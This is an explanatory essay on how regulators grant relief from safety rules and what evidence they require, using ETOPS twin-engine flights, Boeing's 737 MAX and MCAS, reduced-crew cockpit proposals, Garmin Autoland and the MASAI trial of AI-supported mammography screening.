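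Lynn Helms, then head of the FAA, had told Boeing that it would be "a cold day in hell" before he allowed such flights. His main objection concerned what would happen after an engine failed. The aircraft would have to fly lower, where ice is more likely, and Helms doubted that the remaining engine could keep it in the air while also powering the de-icing, hydraulics and electronics. Better engine reliability would not have resolved that objection, so Boeing added a fourth electrical generator and enough fire suppression in the cargo hold to last until landing. According to DeSantis, these changes reportedly won Helms over. The twins got their exemption by meeting requirements that many three- and four-engine aircraft did not have to meet.

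### A failure rate for each distance

The FAA calls this relief ETOPS, now short for "extended operations". In 1977 it allowed flights in the Caribbean, where the weather is mild and airports are plentiful, to go up to 75 minutes from an airport. It raised the limit to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988, and since 2007 it has allowed longer distances on some remote routes.

Each time limit has a ceiling on how often engines may shut down in flight. In the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the ceilings are 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for 120 minutes, 0.02 for 180 minutes and 0.01 for most flights beyond that. A 207-minute allowance in the North Pacific keeps the 0.02 ceiling. The rates are 12-month averages across all aircraft worldwide with the same combination of airframe and engine. A training document from ARSA (2024), a trade association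 for aircraft repair stations, quotes the same figures for 120 and 180 minutes from the current regulations.

The FAA introduced the ceilings a little after it began granting relief. DeSantis places the 0.05 figure in the FAA's 1984 draft guidance, but cites the 1988 version for it. The FAA wrote in *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003) that it approved aircraft from 1985 to 1989 without a defined reliability standard. Instead, it looked for the cause of every engine problem and required a fix. The 1988 guidance kept that practice and added the ceilings.

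An aircraft type normally needs at least 250,000 engine-hours of service before approval. Under the 1988 guidance, an airline also needed a year's experience with the aircraft before flying 120 minutes from an airport, and another year at 120 minutes before moving to 180. The FAA could shorten these periods if the airline had equivalent experience.

### The chance of losing both engines

Take a ten-hour flight by a twin whose engines shut down 0.02 times per 1,000 hours, or once in 50,000. The two engines run for 20 hours between them, so the chance that one stops is 20/50,000, or one in 2,500. If the nearest airport is three hours away, the chance that the other engine also stops on the way there is 3/50,000. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is

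(20 / 50,000) × (3 / 50,000) ≈ 1 in 42 million.

The same calculation for each limit gives these results:

| Maximum time from an airport | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance of losing both engines in ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes (piston engines, 1952) | 0.25 | 1 in 800,000 |
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 10 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 42 million |
| 240 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 125 million |

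These figures overstate the risk somewhat, because an aircraft spends only part of a flight at the maximum distance. They show why the FAA could extend the limit and still reduce the danger. The calculation multiplies by the failure rate twice and by the distance once, so an aircraft whose engines fail half as often can fly up to four times as far from an airport without added risk. The advisory group that prepared the 2007 rule used a similar formula. The group multiplied the route length by the average distance to an airport and by the square of the failure rate, and aimed to keep the product constant.

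By the rule of three, proving directly that twins lose both engines less than once in 42 million flights would take about 125 million flights without a double failure. The FAA needed only the rate of single shutdowns, which are common enough to count. An engine type at the ceiling of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours would have about five in 250,000 engine-hours. A type with a true rate of 0.05 would have only a 1.5% chance of five or fewer in that time.

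Airlines could also collect this evidence while the rule was still in force. An engine runs much the same over Kansas as over the Atlantic, and when one stops over Kansas, the aircraft lands nearby. An automated car waiting at a red arrow produces no such evidence. A developer who wants relief could look for an equivalent of the single-engine shutdown, a frequent, survivable error that the software makes while the rule still protects people. The developer would then have to show how that error leads to the disaster the rule prevents.

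In 1987, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whom the FAA had hired to review ETOPS, found no clear statement of how anyone was assessing the risk. They pointed out that the diversion time limits assumed still air. Headwinds could lengthen a diversion by 20% or more, perhaps beyond the time the fire suppression would last. They also criticised the FAA for not requiring test flights on one engine, which meant that the first crew to try an approved diversion might have passengers on board. The FAA resisted releasing the report for a year.

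### When engines fail together

The calculation depends on the engines failing independently. If one shutdown in a hundred had a cause that also stopped the other engine, the chance of losing both on the ten-hour flight would rise from one in 42 million to about one in 250,000. Staying closer to an airport would help much less, because the second engine might stop within minutes of the first.

The FAA regarded common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables several engines, as a bigger threat than two unrelated breakdowns. In 1983 an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 nearly lost all three engines because mechanics had wrongly installed the same small part, a detector for metal chips in the oil, in each one. That year an Air Canada 767 also ran out of fuel after its crew converted units incorrectly, and the pilots glided it to a disused air base. Volcanic ash once damaged all four engines of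 a 747 over Alaska. One engine failure can also lead to another, since a worn engine may fail under the extra load after the other one stops. A third or fourth engine offers little protection against most of these causes.

The rules therefore try to prevent a single cause from disabling both engines. Airlines must avoid working on both engines of a twin during the same maintenance visit. If they cannot, a different technician must work on each, or a second qualified person must supervise. Mechanics then have to verify the repair, so that any mistake is found before the aircraft is far out over the ocean. Airlines also track each engine's oil consumption and condition. These precautions remove known ways for both engines to fail together, but they do not guarantee that failures will be independent. Airlines must also carry enough fuel to reach an airport at low altitude after a loss of cabin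 pressure.

The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) describes the agency's approach as "preclude and protect", which means preventing diversions and making any that still happen survivable. In 2003 a United Airlines 777 lost an engine over the Pacific and flew for 177 minutes on the other, against headwinds, before landing safely in Hawaii.

### How an airline can lose its approval

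If the worldwide engine shutdown rate for an aircraft type rises above its limit, the FAA asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it and can then order repairs or withdraw the type's approval. An airline must investigate every engine shutdown in its own fleet, and a high rate triggers a wider review of its maintenance and procedures.

The FAA does not revoke an airline's approval for a high engine-shutdown rate alone, because the rate is erratic in small fleets. In the FAA's example, ten twins that each fly ten hours a day accumulate 73,000 engine-hours a year, so a single shutdown puts them at 0.014 per 1,000 hours, above a ceiling of 0.01. Even if their engines were twice as reliable as the ceiling required, the fleet would have about a 31% chance of exceeding it in any year. But if the FAA finds a common cause or a systemic fault, it can shorten the permitted distance or end the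 approval until the airline fixes the problem. Regulators of small robotaxi fleets could do the same, investigating when a fleet's figures are bad and basing any penalty on the cause.

ETOPS has a very good safety record. ETOPS flights grew from under 1,000 a month in 1985 to over 1,000 a day in 2004, while engine shutdown rates fell by more than half. As of 2013, DeSantis could find no ETOPS flight lost to a danger that the rules were meant to address.

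The FAA approved Boeing's 777 to fly up to 180 minutes from an airport before the aircraft began carrying passengers in 1995. Instead of providing a service record, Boeing had to show that the new design was free of the faults that had stopped engines on earlier aircraft, and test it at length on the ground and in the air. DeSantis argues that these tests could replace service experience because manufacturers had introduced new engines many times before and knew how they failed. A company with a new kind of AI system usually lacks that history.

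### Moving pilots to the 737 MAX

Airline pilots must qualify on each type of aircraft they fly. When a manufacturer updates a type, the FAA decides how much extra training pilots need, which can range from reading a bulletin to practising in a full simulator. Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more efficient Airbus, and promised airlines that their 737 pilots would not need simulator sessions. It agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required them.

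The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which could push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose back down. At first MCAS worked only in rare manoeuvres at high speed, and only when two different kinds of sensor indicated a problem. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. It now depended on one sensor measuring the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, although every MAX carried two. The House Transportation Committee (2020) said that using only one went against long-standing engineering principles and an FAA requirement.

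That March, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, arguing that pilots would hardly ever encounter it. The FAA's training staff agreed, without knowing that MCAS would also work at low speeds. They then chose a short computer course instead of simulator training. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to compensate airlines. The government prosecuted one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

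### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so the law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's own employees. They act on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer pays their salaries. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing. Unlike self-certification, delegation involves an approval before sale, but one of the manufacturer's employees may give it.

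The Transportation Department's inspector general later audited the process and found, AVweb reports, that Boeing and the FAA had followed established procedures, but that weaknesses in the FAA's guidance led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. Boeing had presented the software as a change to an existing system, so it drew less scrutiny than a new one would have. FAA engineers who did not know how much MCAS had changed had little reason to take the work back.

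Delegation can work, as it did for ETOPS, when the FAA also relied on Boeing's data and tests. DeSantis attributes that success partly to Boeing's interest in safe aircraft. Boeing had the same interest in the MAX, but it also had a strong commercial reason to play down MCAS. Shutdowns in airline service would have exposed an exaggerated claim about engines for ETOPS, but nobody was collecting comparable figures on how pilots responded when MCAS malfunctioned.

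### The four-second assumption

Boeing's safety analysis assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, the pilots would recognise and start correcting the problem within about four seconds, using a procedure they already knew. But in a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as catastrophic. Congressional investigators found that Boeing had not told the FAA about this. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists Boeing's assumptions about pilots who were unfamiliar with MCAS among the faults the committee found.

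The assumption determined how reliable MCAS had to be. Under the FAA's guidance, a failure that would destroy an aircraft should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours, while a failure that the crew can manage may occur once in 100,000. Boeing classified a false activation in normal flight as manageable. If a failure happened once in 100,000 hours, pilots would have to cope with it 9,999 times out of 10,000 to keep crashes to one in a billion hours. In airline service, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on three known flights. Two crashed, and the pilots of the other landed safely with help from an off-duty colleague who happened to be in the cockpit.

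Most companies that ask for relief from a rule say that their machine is more reliable than people, but Boeing's case for less training relied on an assumption that overestimated how reliable people were. The same weakness can appear wherever a company counts on a human to catch the software's mistakes.

### Two crashes and the official findings

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots of the existing procedure. That December, it estimated that without a correction, the MAX might have about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's decades of use. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

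On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the total deaths in MAX crashes to 346. The crew had begun the recommended procedure and switched off the tail's electric motor, but they could not move the tail by hand at the speed they were flying. Regulators then grounded the MAX around the world, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months.

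The House Transportation Committee's Democratic majority published its findings in September 2020. *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". When the FAA let the MAX fly again that November, it required MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once each time they detected a steep angle. It also required pilots to train in a simulator. Boeing had dropped its opposition to that training in January, ten months after the second crash.

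### The 2020 reform law

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that can move an aircraft's controls without the pilot's command. The FAA must approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf, and manufacturers may not interfere with these employees' work. The law also requires the FAA to review its assumptions about how pilots respond to failures.

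The inspector general's audit, published two months later, made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted them all. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reports that the agency still lacked thorough oversight of the Boeing employees who approved designs. In February 2024, an expert panel that the law created reported that some of these employees still doubted they could raise concerns without retaliation. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown off a new MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts, a manufacturing failure that better scrutiny of designs would not have caught.

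Parts of the law have been slow to take effect. It required the FAA to make manufacturers adopt formal systems for finding and managing hazards. The agency did not issue that rule until April 2024, more than a year late, and gave existing manufacturers until 2027 to comply.

Congress has also granted relief from the Act itself, which barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Boeing had not finished certifying two more versions of the MAX, and argued that pilots would be safer if every version had the same alerts. Congress exempted both versions that month, on condition that Boeing develop another source of data on the wings' angle and a way to silence false stall warnings, for older MAXs as well as new ones.

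The FAA is returning some delegated work to Boeing in stages. In 2019 it took over issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue the certificates again in alternate weeks, while its own inspectors issued the rest. The FAA can therefore compare Boeing's inspections with its own, but it does not appear to have published a defect rate at which Boeing would lose this permission again, although it published a comparable limit for engines.

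## The second airline pilot

Boeing's safety analysis for the 737 MAX assumed pilots would catch a software fault within seconds. Airline rules also rely on pilots to catch each other's mistakes. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), European rules require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet and of any other airliner with more than nine passenger seats.

A single pilot may set the wrong altitude, have a heart attack or fall asleep. In an emergency, flying the aircraft, finding the right checklist, talking to the controller and choosing an airport may be more than one person can manage. Authorities have also had to consider deliberate crashes since March 2015, when, as Airways' *Europe Rejects Proposal to Fly With Just One Pilot* recounts, a Germanwings pilot locked his colleague out of the cockpit and crashed the airliner, killing 150 people. Airlines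 had reinforced cockpit doors after September 2001 to keep hijackers out.

EASA responded by recommending that at least two people stay in the cockpit at all times, as American rules already required. One of them could be a flight attendant, who can open the door for a returning pilot but cannot fly the plane. The recommendation therefore serves a different purpose from a rule requiring two pilots. A year later EASA let airlines decide whether to follow it after assessing the risk.

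### How two pilots check each other

The pilot flying controls the aircraft, usually through the autopilot, while the pilot monitoring handles the radio and watches. Suppose a controller clears them to climb to 37,000 feet. The pilot monitoring reads the instruction back so the controller can correct any mistake. The pilot flying dials 37,000 into the autopilot and says the number aloud. The pilot monitoring compares the setting with what she heard, and both check on their displays that the autopilot has accepted the new altitude. If the aircraft then climbs past 37,000 feet, she says so. If the pilot flying gives no sensible answer to two such calls, she takes control, because he may be ill.

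Two pilots can still make the same mistake. Both may be tired or mishear the same word, and a junior pilot may hesitate to correct a captain.

Medical standards for airline pilots are also based on having two pilots. Aviation doctors have long accepted a risk of about 1% a year that a pilot will suddenly become incapacitated, which is roughly one in a million per hour. The usual justification is based on the assumptions that only a tenth of flying time is critical and that the other pilot would fail to take over one time in a hundred. Multiplying the three figures gives one crash in a billion hours, the same limit regulators set for catastrophic equipment failures. Without a second pilot, the same calculation gives one crash in ten million hours.

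### Where the machine already outranks people

In July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both planes had a collision-avoidance system, which exchanges radio signals with other aircraft and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The system told the Russian crew to climb, but a controller told them to descend. They obeyed the controller, while the cargo crew descended as their system instructed. The controller was handling the traffic alone because his colleague was resting, a habit their employer tolerated at night.

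The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, then stated explicitly that crews must follow the system even if a controller tells them the opposite. In the last half-minute, the system has better information than the controller, whose radar picture is seconds old and does not show what the system has advised. The system also coordinates the two crews, which works only if both obey it. A pilot who judged the situation better than the system could still cause a collision by acting on her own judgement.

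Automatic landing addresses misperception by pilots. An airliner lands at about 140 knots, or 72 metres a second, so a pilot who can see 75 metres ahead sees each stretch of runway about one second before reaching it. In fog that thick, airlines must generally let the autopilot land. British regulators in the 1960s wanted automatic landing to cause no more than one fatal accident in ten million landings. American certification guidance has allowed the aircraft to miss the permitted touchdown area in any one direction no more than once in a million landings.

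Proving the American figure directly would take three million landings, by the rule of three. Manufacturers need far fewer because each landing yields a measurement as well as a pass or a fail. Suppose an aircraft may touch down up to 50 feet either side of the centreline, and its landings scatter in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 feet. A miss is then five standard deviations out and happens about once in 1.7 million landings. A hundred test landings would estimate the standard deviation only to within about 14%, and if the true figure were 11.4 feet, the aircraft would miss once in 90,000 landings. Manufacturers therefore add thousands of simulated landings with varied winds, weights and faults. They also limit automatic landing to approved runways and moderate winds, and fit several autopilot channels that check one another.

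Regulators can demand such numbers because the task is narrow. It has few inputs, its bad outcomes are easy to define, and the airline can choose not to use the system in the wrong conditions. The second pilot has to notice whatever is wrong and help, and nobody knows how to estimate the distribution of outcomes for a task that broad.

### When the autopilot hands back control

Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the Airbus A330's speed sensors. Without reliable airspeed readings, the autopilot disconnected. The captain had gone to rest about eight minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot identified the problem. The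 captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and could not work it out either. Less than three minutes later the aircraft hit the ocean, killing all 228 people on board.

The airspeed readings had been wrong for less than a minute. French investigators found that the co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. Autopilots do nearly all the flying in cruise, so pilots get little practice flying by hand there, and then have to take over when the instruments are confusing. An autopilot's record over thousands of calm hours does not include the minutes after it disconnects.

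Having two pilots at the controls does not guarantee safety. Flight 447 crashed with two, although other crews had kept control after similar failures. The captain's return to the cockpit is more relevant to proposals for smaller crews, because he was experienced and arrived quickly but had missed the events that explained what he was seeing.

### The proposal to let one pilot sleep

Long flights often carry three or four pilots, who take turns resting while two stay at the controls. Under *extended minimum-crew operations*, two pilots would make the whole trip. Both would be at the controls for take-off and landing, but during cruise one would sleep while the other flew alone. Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA for approval between 2019 and 2022, according to Travel Tomorrow. Flying the whole trip with a single pilot is a separate and more distant idea.

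Pilots already fly alone for short periods. European guidance on "controlled rest" lets one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes, then take 20 minutes to wake up properly before taking control. The new proposal would let a pilot fly alone for about two and a half hours, possibly more than once per flight.

EASA commissioned a study of the idea from Dutch and German aerospace researchers. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) described how two pilots handle some two dozen situations, from a routine call to a fuel leak, and asked what would change if one of them were asleep. They drew on earlier research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of European pilots and two simulator experiments. One experiment, in an Airbus A320 simulator, examined fatigue, boredom and grogginess after waking, and the other, in an A350 simulator, examined normal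 flight and emergencies.

### What the researchers found

Some results favoured the manufacturers. Pilots flying alone in the A320 simulator rated their workload as comfortable, and crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as without one. But the sample was small, and the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started, so the experiment did not test how well crews respond when a fire wakes one of them.

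Earlier studies suggest that grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes, so the procedure in the A350 experiment barred the waking pilot from decisions for a fixed time. Most participants found this hard to follow, particularly when the captain was the one waking. If an aircraft loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people can typically act for only 15 to 30 seconds. Rutten and colleagues doubted that a sleeping pilot could wake, understand what had happened and put on a mask in that time.

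The pilot left at the controls may not stay alert either. In the simulator, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. These reports come from pilots, who have an interest in the outcome, but many survey respondents also said that under present rules they had fallen asleep or seen a colleague do so. The lone pilot would also have to stay strapped in for two and a half hours, while healthy pilots use the toilet about every two hours.

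Incapacitation is rare, at about one in a million for pilots aged 55 to 65. If that is a rate per hour, a pilot who flies alone for five hours becomes incapacitated on about one flight in 200,000. In a 1971 simulation, other crew members took 90 seconds on average to notice subtle incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect every form of it as well as a person. A flight attendant who checked every 15 minutes would find an incapacitated pilot after seven and a half minutes on average, and cargo flights may have no flight attendant. The autopilot would probably keep the aircraft level in the meantime, so late discovery would be fatal only if something else went wrong or the pilot slumped onto the controls.

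Cross-checking was the hardest function to replace. In a simulated medical emergency in the cabin, one pilot working alone chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the mistake only when the other pilot returned. Software can check predictable tasks, such as dialling in the altitude from a controller's digital message, but Rutten and colleagues found no system that could check every decision.

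The researchers concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They did not show that solo cruise is more dangerous by any particular amount. Manufacturers had withheld the details of several systems meant to support the lone pilot, and EASA notes that the study took the current cockpit as its reference. Airbus could fairly object that nobody has tested the cockpit it intends to build, but the researchers could hardly assume safety benefits from equipment they knew so little about.

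### What EASA has done since

EASA had already postponed its decision from 2027 to 2030, as Aviacionline's *EASA Delays Decision on Reduced-Crew Operations to 2030* reported. After the study, it changed the aim of the rule-making project from smaller crews to "smart cockpits", which would monitor pilots' alertness and reduce their workload. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) lists that project as on hold.

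EASA says it will consider smaller crews only after the new systems have proved their benefit in two-pilot flying, much as airlines first counted engine failures over land. Two-pilot flights can reveal how often an alertness monitor misses a drowsy pilot while a colleague is still beside him. EASA is separately writing general requirements for trustworthy AI and plans to finish them in 2027. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that companies demonstrated cockpit AI systems in Cologne in September 2026.

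### Who wants smaller crews

Airbus argues that pilots would rest better. Sleeping in a bunk should be more restful than napping in the seat, but Rutten and colleagues could not tell whether pilots would be less tired overall. Airlines could also send two pilots on some flights that now need three or four, which would ease a pilot shortage, according to AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase*. Airlines disagree about the idea. Aviacionaldia's *European regulator rules out single pilot flying by 2030* (2023) reports that Cathay Pacific had discussed smaller crews with manufacturers, while Air France's chief executive said that single-pilot flying was not a priority.

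The manufacturers' position has some historical support. Airliners once carried a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer, and accident rates kept falling as equipment replaced them. But each of those changes left two pilots to check each other.

The savings are uncertain. Rutten and colleagues expected little financial benefit unless regulators also let a two-pilot crew work longer hours, and they found no sign that regulators planned to. Suppose regulators did allow longer hours, dropping one pilot saved $3,000 per flight, and a crash cost $3 billion. Under the basic inequality, solo cruise would then be justified as long as it added less than one crash per million flights. Airliners now have a fatal accident only about once in several million flights, so solo cruise could meet this standard even if the accident rate rose to several times today's. EASA's test of equivalent safety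 would allow no increase, and passengers would probably agree with EASA.

Pilots' unions say money is driving the proposal. The European Cockpit Association has long opposed it, and the transport workers' federation ITF has joined the unions' campaign, "Safety Starts with 2", as it announced in *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. Unions also have jobs to protect, as AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* points out. Their best evidence is the study, which EASA commissioned and neither the unions nor the manufacturers controlled.

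### Forty years of exemptions for small jets

For decades, the United States has let some pilots fly two-pilot jets alone. Some versions of Cessna's Citation need only one pilot if they carry extra equipment, while larger versions require two. In 1984 the FAA began granting conditional exemptions for the larger versions because no data showed that flying the smaller jets alone was less safe than flying the larger ones with two pilots. It also expected the exemption to produce data for a possible change to the rule.

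The FAA ended the practice in September 2026. Its *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) describes a review that began in 2024 and found incomplete records, improper training and falsified pilot checks. In one group of 14 training providers that held exemptions, 13 lost them or failed to get them extended. Over 18 years, the exempted jets flown by one pilot had crashed about twice as often as Citations designed for one pilot.

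That comparison is weaker than it sounds. The FAA counted accidents per aircraft rather than per hour, so the difference would disappear if the exempted jets flew twice as much. It also compared them with other models flown by one pilot, although the obvious comparison was with the same jets flown by two. Ryan (2026), in *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*, reports that two operators' groups have asked for the data. The failures of supervision are harder to dispute. Training schools held the exemptions but had no further contact with pilots after endorsing them, so a pilot might keep flying alone without knowing that the exemption had lapsed.

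### Landing without a pilot

Many small aircraft have only one pilot, and if she collapses, the passengers usually cannot land the plane. In that emergency, a passenger can start Garmin's Autoland system by pressing a button, or it starts by itself when the pilot stops responding. The system then chooses an airport, announces the planned landing by radio, lands and stops.

Garmin Autoland's first reported use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025, when it landed a Beechcraft King Air at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) quotes a Garmin statement confirming the landing. The cabin had lost pressure, but neither pilot had collapsed. According to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*, the two pilots put on oxygen masks and chose to leave the system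 engaged. They could have intervened if it had made a mistake.

Daleo (2026) reports in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* that more than 2,500 aircraft had the system by October 2026, and that this was still the only recorded activation in an emergency. One success in one attempt shows, with 95% confidence, only that the system fails less than 95% of the time. Evidence of its reliability has to come from test flights and simulations.

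Autoland is worth having even with only modest evidence that it works, because passengers whose pilot is unconscious will nearly always crash without it. A system that worked half the time would save many of them. But it would be a very poor substitute for a second airline pilot, who the doctors assumed in their calculation would take over successfully 99 times out of 100.

### The average pilot or the pair

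Airliners now have two pilots who check each other's work, so software that was only as reliable as the average pilot would be less safe than the crew it replaced. Suppose a pilot flying alone makes a serious error on one flight in 10,000, and a second pilot catches 95% of those errors in time. The two together then miss a serious error on one flight in 200,000. Software that flew alone and made serious errors as often as the average pilot would have 20 times as many uncaught errors as the crew.

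In solo cruise, software would take over the colleague's job of catching errors. Suppose it catches 99% of ordinary errors but none of those that follow a sensor failure like the one on flight 447, and that a tenth of serious errors follow such failures. It then catches 89% overall, so more than twice as many errors get through as with a human colleague, even though the software is better than her in nine cases out of ten. A checking system that shares the autopilot's sensors is open to this kind of common-cause failure, whereas a person can at least look out of the window or doubt the instruments.

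Guarding against a pilot who intends harm is harder still, because a system that could stop a suicidal pilot would need the power to overrule any pilot, including one who was right. The 737 MAX crashes showed how dangerous even a weaker power of that kind can be. EASA wants a smart cockpit to include a way to prevent security threats, but nobody has yet shown how such a cockpit would distinguish a descent meant to crash the plane from an emergency descent.

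EASA compares solo cruise with today's two-pilot flying. But if the new systems work, two pilots who have them will be safer than two pilots are now. Using the figures above, and assuming the second pilot and the software make mistakes independently, together they would miss about 0.5% of the first pilot's errors, while the software alone would miss 11%. Even if a single pilot in a very good cockpit might one day be as safe as today's two-pilot crews, passengers would still be less safe than with two pilots in that same cockpit.

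## The second reader of mammograms

Breast cancer screening has a two-person rule similar to the one for airline pilots, but researchers can test what happens without it because the work is done at a desk and a mistake harms one woman instead of a plane full of passengers. No airline would fly half its passengers with a single pilot to compare accident rates. Researchers in Sweden relaxed the screening rule for a randomly chosen half of about 100,000 women and counted the cancers that screening missed. Companies seeking exemptions seldom have such direct evidence of how often things go wrong once a rule no longer applies.

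### Why two radiologists read each scan

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* reports that European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each one. In Germany, a binding national guideline requires it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German procedure. Two radiologists read the scan independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist, and if the suspicion remains, the clinic recalls the woman for more tests.

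The rule guards against misperception and fatigue. A radiologist may read hundreds of scans a week. Fewer than one in a hundred shows cancer, and the signs can be faint. A second reader catches some cancers the first misses, and the discussion prevents some false alarms.

Older studies generally found that a second reader detects a few more cancers for every 10,000 women screened. If the number is five, radiologists do 2,000 extra readings for each extra cancer. Those readings would take about 28 hours at about 50 seconds each, the average for German radiologists using AI-supported software. Britain screens about 2.1 million women a year, and at the same pace its second readings would take about 29,000 hours. Even with two readers, the German programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to figures cited in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

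In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. American radiologists recall about one woman in ten, compared with one in fifty in the Swedish trial. Their caution may partly make up for the lack of a second reader, but it also gives many more healthy women false alarms.

### How the Swedish trial assigned readers

The trial, called MASAI, ran at four sites in south-west Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the usual two readers or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, a program called Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, scored each scan's risk of cancer from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read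 those that scored 10 and any that the program failed to score.

The program also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. Radiologists were told to read each scan before displaying the marks. The program separately flagged the riskiest 1% or so of scans, and radiologists were supposed to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The 16 radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read, so they knew which group they were reading, but the women did not know their group.

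| | AI-supported | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group and found 29% more cancers (95% interval 9% to 51%). They recalled 83 more women and found 76 more cancers, with only seven more false positives. At 50 seconds each, the avoided readings would have taken about 670 hours, so whether the change saves money depends largely on the price of the software.

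MASAI removed the second reader from most scans and, at the same time, gave the remaining reader a risk score and, on the riskier scans, marks showing where to look. The trial therefore provides no evidence that one radiologist without this help is as good as two. A programme that used the score to save staff time but left out the marks could not rely on this result.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

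*Interval cancers* are a better measure than the detection rate of whether screening misses dangerous cancers. Doctors diagnose them after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's final screening. They include the cancers that readers missed, and they tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. The detection rate can rise even when a program is poor at spotting aggressive tumours, because it may be finding more small, slow ones.

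MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. A margin is necessary because no trial can show that two rates are exactly equal. Finding "no significant difference" is not enough, because a small trial will usually miss a real difference. Aurora's and Waymo's studies of warning beacons had this problem. MASAI's margin was 20%, so the trial had to show with 95% confidence that the AI group's rate of interval cancers was less than 1.2 times the other group's.

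The trial passed narrowly. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group (82 women) and 1.76 in the other (93 women). The ratio is 0.88, with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial would have failed if the AI group had had two more interval cancers, or if both groups had had 88, which would have raised the upper limit to about 1.34.

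Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) describes the result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that AI-supported screening probably does not raise the rate by more than 18%, which would be about one extra interval cancer for every 3,200 women.

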